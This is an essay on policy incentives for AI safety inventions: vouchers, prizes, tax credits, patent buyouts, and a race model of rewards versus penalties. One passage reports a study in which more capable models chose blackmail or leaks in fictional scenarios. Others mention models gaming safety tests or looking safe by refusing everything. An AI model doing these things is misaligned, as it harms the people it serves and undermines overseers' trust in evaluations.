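A law that pays companies for publishing safety methods has to define a safety method. In the Orphan Drug Act, Congress could define rare diseases with a simple limit of 200,000 patients, which a company can check before it runs any trials, but AI safety has no comparable number. A similar scheme for AI would also need an organisation to certify inventions and a reward large enough to pay for the research behind them.

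### Safety methods that also make models more capable

Some methods, such as training on human feedback, improve both safety and capability. If a scheme rewarded every such method, the public would pay AI companies to improve their main product.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading.
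2. They combined these into one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
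|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

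The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests were hardly distinct from them. A company could train a larger model, score higher on those three safety tests and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

These results compare different models from 2024. A test that fails at comparing models can still be useful for judging a method. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but researchers can still use it to compare two ways of adjusting the same model's confidence.

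Later work found other problems with safety tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a main score of

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

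which is higher than five of the 21 real models managed. Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and it counts a failed attempt as safe. A small Llama model came out as the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, although it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. It may have been too weak to do much damage.

The link between capability and safety also depends on the test. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when operating a computer over many steps. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation weakened from −44% among 21 models to −16% among 40.

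A newer model can also be more dangerous just because it can do more. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon.

It may still be possible to identify safety inventions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than their general capability would predict. A scheme could reward that extra improvement.

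### Who would certify an invention, and how

An organisation that already tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be better suited than the patent office to assess safety inventions, because patent examiners check whether an invention is new, not how well it works. Caputo suggests that regulators offer free evaluations along with a safety accreditation, which a company could use to attract customers or get cheaper insurance. The same evaluators could certify inventions.

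Evaluators would test the same model with and without the invention, using questions the applicant had not seen. Suppose models usually gain 0.8 points of safety on a test for every point of capability. If a new training method raised capability by five points and safety by six, the capability gain would account for four of the six safety points, so the scheme would reward only the other two. A method that raised safety by five points and left capability unchanged would be rewarded for all five.

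The 0.8 would be a rough estimate, since models differ in many ways besides capability. The evaluators would also have to check that the model still helped with harmless requests, because a model can easily look safe by refusing everything.

The certifier could copy the two stages of the orphan drug system by giving a research plan a provisional designation and granting the reward only after tests show that the method works. It would also have to stop companies from labeling part of an ordinary product as a "safety" component, as drug companies defined subsets of common diseases as rare diseases. As one safeguard, it could withhold part of the reward until other developers had adopted the method.

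### Why a longer monopoly would not be enough

Suppose a tool that detects AI-assisted fraud costs $50 million to develop and would earn $5 million a year while its developer has the exclusive right to sell it. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, five years of protection are worth about $20 million and ten are worth about $34 million. Even 20 years of protection from the first sale would be worth only about $49 million. To cover the development cost in ten years, the tool would have to earn about $7.5 million a year.

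An AI safety tool, like a new antibiotic, might be worth far more to society than it earns, because it could protect people who never pay for it. A monopoly would also keep competitors from using it, which is a bigger drawback for a safety tool than for most products.

### Rewards that a company can sell

One alternative is to reward the inventor with something that a company with a larger market would value. The United States has done this since 2007 with priority review vouchers. A company that wins FDA approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease gets a voucher for faster review of a different drug, which the FDA then aims to complete in six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher for one of its own drugs with a larger market or sell it to another company. Congress later added vouchers for treatments for rare childhood diseases and for treatments against threats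 such as biological weapons.

Four months of extra sales can be worth a lot. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that companies had sold 17 of the 31 vouchers awarded by September 2019, for about $67 million to $350 million each. Prices are still high. Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell, for $190 million, a voucher it received in September 2026, and RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports a similar sale.

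A $190 million voucher would more than pay for the fraud detector if it were certain to work. If the developer had to spend the $50 million upfront and wait three years for the voucher, the voucher would be worth about $151 million at the start. The developer could then break even on average with a one-in-three chance of success, even with no sales.

The vouchers have been much better at transferring money than at creating drugs. In *Priority without progress*, Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026) examined all 14 vouchers the FDA awarded for neglected diseases up to 2024. FDA approval typically came about nine years after a country with the disease first approved or used the product. Benznidazole, a Chagas disease drug that Roche introduced in 1971, earned a voucher in 2017.

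Miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, shows how profitable this could be:

- India approved the drug in 2002, after a World Health Organization programme had helped to develop it.
- Paladin Labs bought it for $8.5 million in 2008, and Knight Therapeutics took it over in 2014.
- Knight submitted data from existing studies to the FDA, received a voucher and sold it for $125 million.
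- Patients still faced shortages. A course of treatment cost about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan.

Some products were new, though. Bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug that also had public and charitable funding, has since provided about 800,000 courses of treatment.

Rewarding old drugs would matter less if the vouchers had also brought in many new ones. In 2020, GAO reviewed three studies of the programmes, and only one found any effect on drug development. That study, *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (2019), found that vouchers for childhood diseases did not increase the rate at which new drugs entered trials, but that drugs already in trials advanced from phase 1 to phase 2 more often. Longer exclusivity for antibiotics also seems to have helped existing candidates more than new research.

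Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), who worked at the FDA, partly disagree in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. They found that more drugs for tropical diseases were in development than before, but mainly for malaria and tuberculosis. A researcher interviewed by GAO also thought the vouchers worked best for these two diseases, where a drug has better commercial prospects. If so, a voucher can make a nearly profitable project worth pursuing but does little for the most neglected diseases.

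All seven companies that GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, although the companies had an obvious interest in keeping the voucher scheme. *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in rare disease companies has risen since Congress renewed the scheme for childhood diseases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because investment can rise for many other reasons.

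An AI scheme should therefore reward only methods that developers are not already using, and require the inventor to make them available cheaply. People have proposed similar reforms to the drug vouchers. But one drug company warned GAO that requiring a drug to be approved first in the United States would delay its arrival in the countries that need it most. An AI developer might similarly hold back a safety method until it received the certificate. The certifier could prevent this by recording the application date and letting the developer release the method immediately.

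The criteria should also be public and specific. In November 2026 the FDA paused a separate voucher scheme run by its commissioner. According to *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026), experts had consistently questioned how the agency chose the winners.

### What an AI voucher could offer

Faster drug review has no obvious equivalent in AI. Developers can generally release a model in the United States without government approval, so there is no review to speed up. If Congress introduced mandatory safety reviews, a voucher for a shorter one would be a bad idea, because it would reward a safety invention by letting another company release a powerful model with less scrutiny.

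A voucher could instead extend the patent on some other product by a year. Suppose a drug company would earn an extra $400 million from one more year without generic competition, and buys the voucher from the safety inventor for $190 million. Patients and insurers would pay the extra $400 million, of which the inventor would receive $190 million and the drug company would keep $210 million. Paying the inventor $190 million directly would be cheaper.

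Drug vouchers also have less obvious drawbacks. The FDA told GAO that more than 11 of its offices worked on the programmes, sometimes to the detriment of public health priorities. Each voucher may also sell for less if the government awards more of them. A scheme that certified 50 AI safety inventions a year could oversupply the market.

### Faster patents and free patents: the green technology experience

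A patent office could also examine safety inventions first. Several offices have tried this with environmental technology. In slides from 2013, Dechezlepretre said that some used lists of patent classification codes to define "green" inventions, but most left the decision to examiners.

The programmes cut examination time by 42–75%, according to Mondaq's *green tech fuelled by fast track patents*, which also says that later inventors cited the fast-track patents more. But that may be because inventors chose the fast track for their best ideas. Dechezlepretre (2013), in *Fast-tracking 'green' patent applications*, found that applicants requested it for only 1–20% of eligible applications, depending on the office. He concluded that most applicants had a strong incentive to keep their applications pending for as long as possible. A pending application lets a company postpone some costs and adjust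 its claims as the market develops.

AI companies might be keener, since a slow patent can arrive after the method is obsolete. Suppose the fraud detector will be useful for five years, and rivals can copy it until the patent is granted. Cutting the wait from three years to one would raise the patent's value from about $7 million to $15 million. That is a useful gain from a cheap reform, but it falls far short of covering $50 million of research.

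Making patents free can also achieve less than expected. In January 2008 several large multinationals set up the Eco-Patent Commons, which let anyone use 248 patents on 94 environmental inventions without paying royalties. The project ended in 2016. *Green Technology Diffusion* found that it had not helped these inventions spread.

Companies may have donated patents they had little use for, and a patent alone often doesn't contain the practical knowledge a user needs. A reward for AI safety inventions should therefore pay for working code, documentation and technical support as well as permission to use the idea.

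### Prizes, purchase commitments and tax credits

Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, which ended in August 2025 with a first prize of $4 million. The organisers could plant flaws in programs and count how many each team found. It would be much harder to write rules for a prize for "honest" AI, because a model might learn to pass the test and still deceive people elsewhere. Small teams may also be unable to fund the research before they win, and teams that lose receive no money from the prize.

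In an advance purchase commitment, a government or charity promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone develops it to an agreed standard. In the best-known example, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Manufacturers received a higher price for early doses in return for supplying later ones cheaply. But their vaccines were already far along in development, so this example is better evidence about expanding supply than about encouraging early research.

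For the fraud detector, a government could promise to buy $2.5 million of subscriptions a year for public hospitals and small banks. Over ten years, these purchases and private sales would together just cover the development cost. The government would pay only if the tool worked, and the people who needed it would get it. But officials would have to describe the product years in advance, which is risky when AI changes so quickly. A commitment to buy whatever reduces successful fraud by a certain amount would stay useful longer than one to buy a particular kind of software.

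A tax credit leaves the choice of project to the company and helps even if the research fails. The developer would get back $12.5 million of its $50 million at the 25% rate for orphan drugs, or $25 million at the original 50% rate. A startup with no profits pays little tax, so it would need to receive the credit in cash. A credit is also the easiest reward to abuse, because a company can claim it by labelling its research as safety work, long before anyone can test the result.

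| Reward for the fraud detector | Value | Covers the $50 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Five protected years | $20 million | No |
| Ten protected years | $34 million | No |
| Ten protected years and a 25% tax credit | $46 million | No |
| Ten protected years and a 50% tax credit | $59 million | Yes |
| Ten protected years and $2.5 million a year in public purchases | $50 million | Barely |
| A voucher that sells for $190 million | $190 million | Yes, almost four times over |

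The best approach would probably combine a modest tax credit or grant to pay for early research with a prize or purchase commitment to reward methods that pass independent tests. Neither requires the inventor to keep competitors from using the method.

### Patent buyouts

In a patent buyout, the government buys a patent, which rewards the inventor and gives the government control over who may use the invention. France did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, when it gave Louis Daguerre a pension and made the process public.

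The difficulty is knowing what to pay. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed using an auction:

1. Companies study the invention and submit sealed bids for the patent.
2. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner. It offers the inventor that amount plus a fixed markup, because inventions usually benefit society more than their owners.
3. If the inventor accepts, the government normally lets everyone use the invention free of charge.
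4. In a few cases, chosen at random, the highest bidder gets the patent and has to pay for it.

Without the fourth step, companies would never win anything, so they would have no reason to bid carefully. The fourth step also makes it riskier for an inventor's friends to push up the price with false bids.

If the fraud detector's patent had ten years left, careful bidders would value it at about $34 million. If the government paid double that price, the inventor would receive about $67 million, enough to pay for the research, and every bank could use the method. A buyout suits safety inventions better than a longer patent does. Judging by the Eco-Patent Commons, the government should also buy the code and some technical help.

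### Buying out a dangerous invention

Caputo suggests regulators could also use buyouts to get more control over particularly dangerous AI advances while still rewarding the people who made them. The government would buy the patent and refuse to license it. This resembles the Atomic Energy Act, which offered inventors awards and compensation when it removed their patent rights.

Kremer's auction would work badly for buying out dangerous inventions. Bidders have to study an invention to value it, so the auction would reveal a dangerous method to the companies most able to use it. The auction also sells some patents to bidders at random, which would put some dangerous ones in private hands. Officials would instead need to negotiate a price in secret, without bids to guide them.

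Even at a fair price, how much a buyout achieves depends on who already knows the method:

| Situation | What the government can buy | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The patent application is still secret | The patent and the inventor's silence | Independent discovery and use abroad |
| The patent office has published the application | The right to sue | Use abroad, and secret use anywhere |
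| The company keeps the method as a trade secret | The information and a promise not to use it | Anyone else who discovers it |
| Researchers have published the method without a patent | Almost nothing | Anyone from using it |

The first case is the most promising, especially if the government also orders the application to be kept secret. But leading AI companies patent few of their training methods, so the third case is probably more common. Caputo himself doubts that governments could control information about AI for long, because rivals catch up quickly.

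A buyout may still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to prepare. For example, $200 million may be a good price for a cheap way to train models that break into hospital networks, if hospitals fix their most serious security flaws before rivals rediscover the method.

Regular buyouts would also give people a reason to invent dangerous things. A developer that could expect $200 million for an alarming method might start looking for one. It could also threaten to publish the method unless the government paid more. The government could reduce this problem by paying only for discoveries made during ordinary research, and no more than the research had cost. However, a company that expected to earn more by using the method would then refuse to sell. A ban on using the method would be cheaper and would also apply to independent discoverers.

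### Rewards compared with penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model of a race to compare rewards with penalties. Two teams compete for a large prize, such as dominating a market for AI. A team that takes safety precautions works at speed 1. A team that skips them works at a higher speed, *s*, but runs a risk, *p*, of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy earns more.

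Suppose *s* is 1.5. If both teams skip precautions, they earn 1.5 times as much per round as two careful teams, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. They are therefore better off being careful if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which is true when *p*, the risk of disaster, is above one third.

But a careless team that races against a careful one wins the whole prize. It earns twice as much as it would by sharing with another careless team, while its careful rival gets almost nothing. Adding up both kinds of race gives 3*s*(1 − *p*) for a careless team and 1 for a careful one. Precautions therefore spread only if

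*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3*s*),

which is about 78% when *s* is 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | Better for both teams | What the teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Han and colleagues then let careful teams give up some of their own speed to influence others. A careful team could penalise a careless one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It could also reward another careful team by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

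In the middle range, where teams need an incentive to be careful, penalties usually reduced carelessness more than rewards did. Penalties could help even if they slowed the careful team as much as the careless one. A reward helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. When the recipient gained 1 and the giver lost 0.5, for example, the risk at which rewarding teams prevailed over careless ones fell from 78% to 67%. Teams that gave rewards also tended to lose out to careful teams that accepted rewards but gave none. A taxpayer-funded reward would avoid this problem.

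When the risk was low, strong penalties discouraged fast development that would have benefited both teams, but rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties potentially more effective when the risk is clearly high.

That advice probably leans too far towards rewards for advanced AI. In the model, only the team that causes a disaster bears the losses. If an AI system disabled a power grid, other people would bear most of the losses, so precautions would be worth taking at a much lower risk than 33%.

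Paying for safety inventions also differs from rewarding a careful team directly, because its main effect in the model would be to reduce how much precautions slow a team down. If better tools cut a careless team's speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.2, the risk above which precautions spread would fall only from 78% to 72%, because even a slightly faster team wins the whole prize. Real markets are less extreme, and customers may prefer a safer product that arrives a month later. But a developer in a close race could still leave out a free safety method to save time, unless the law required it to use one.
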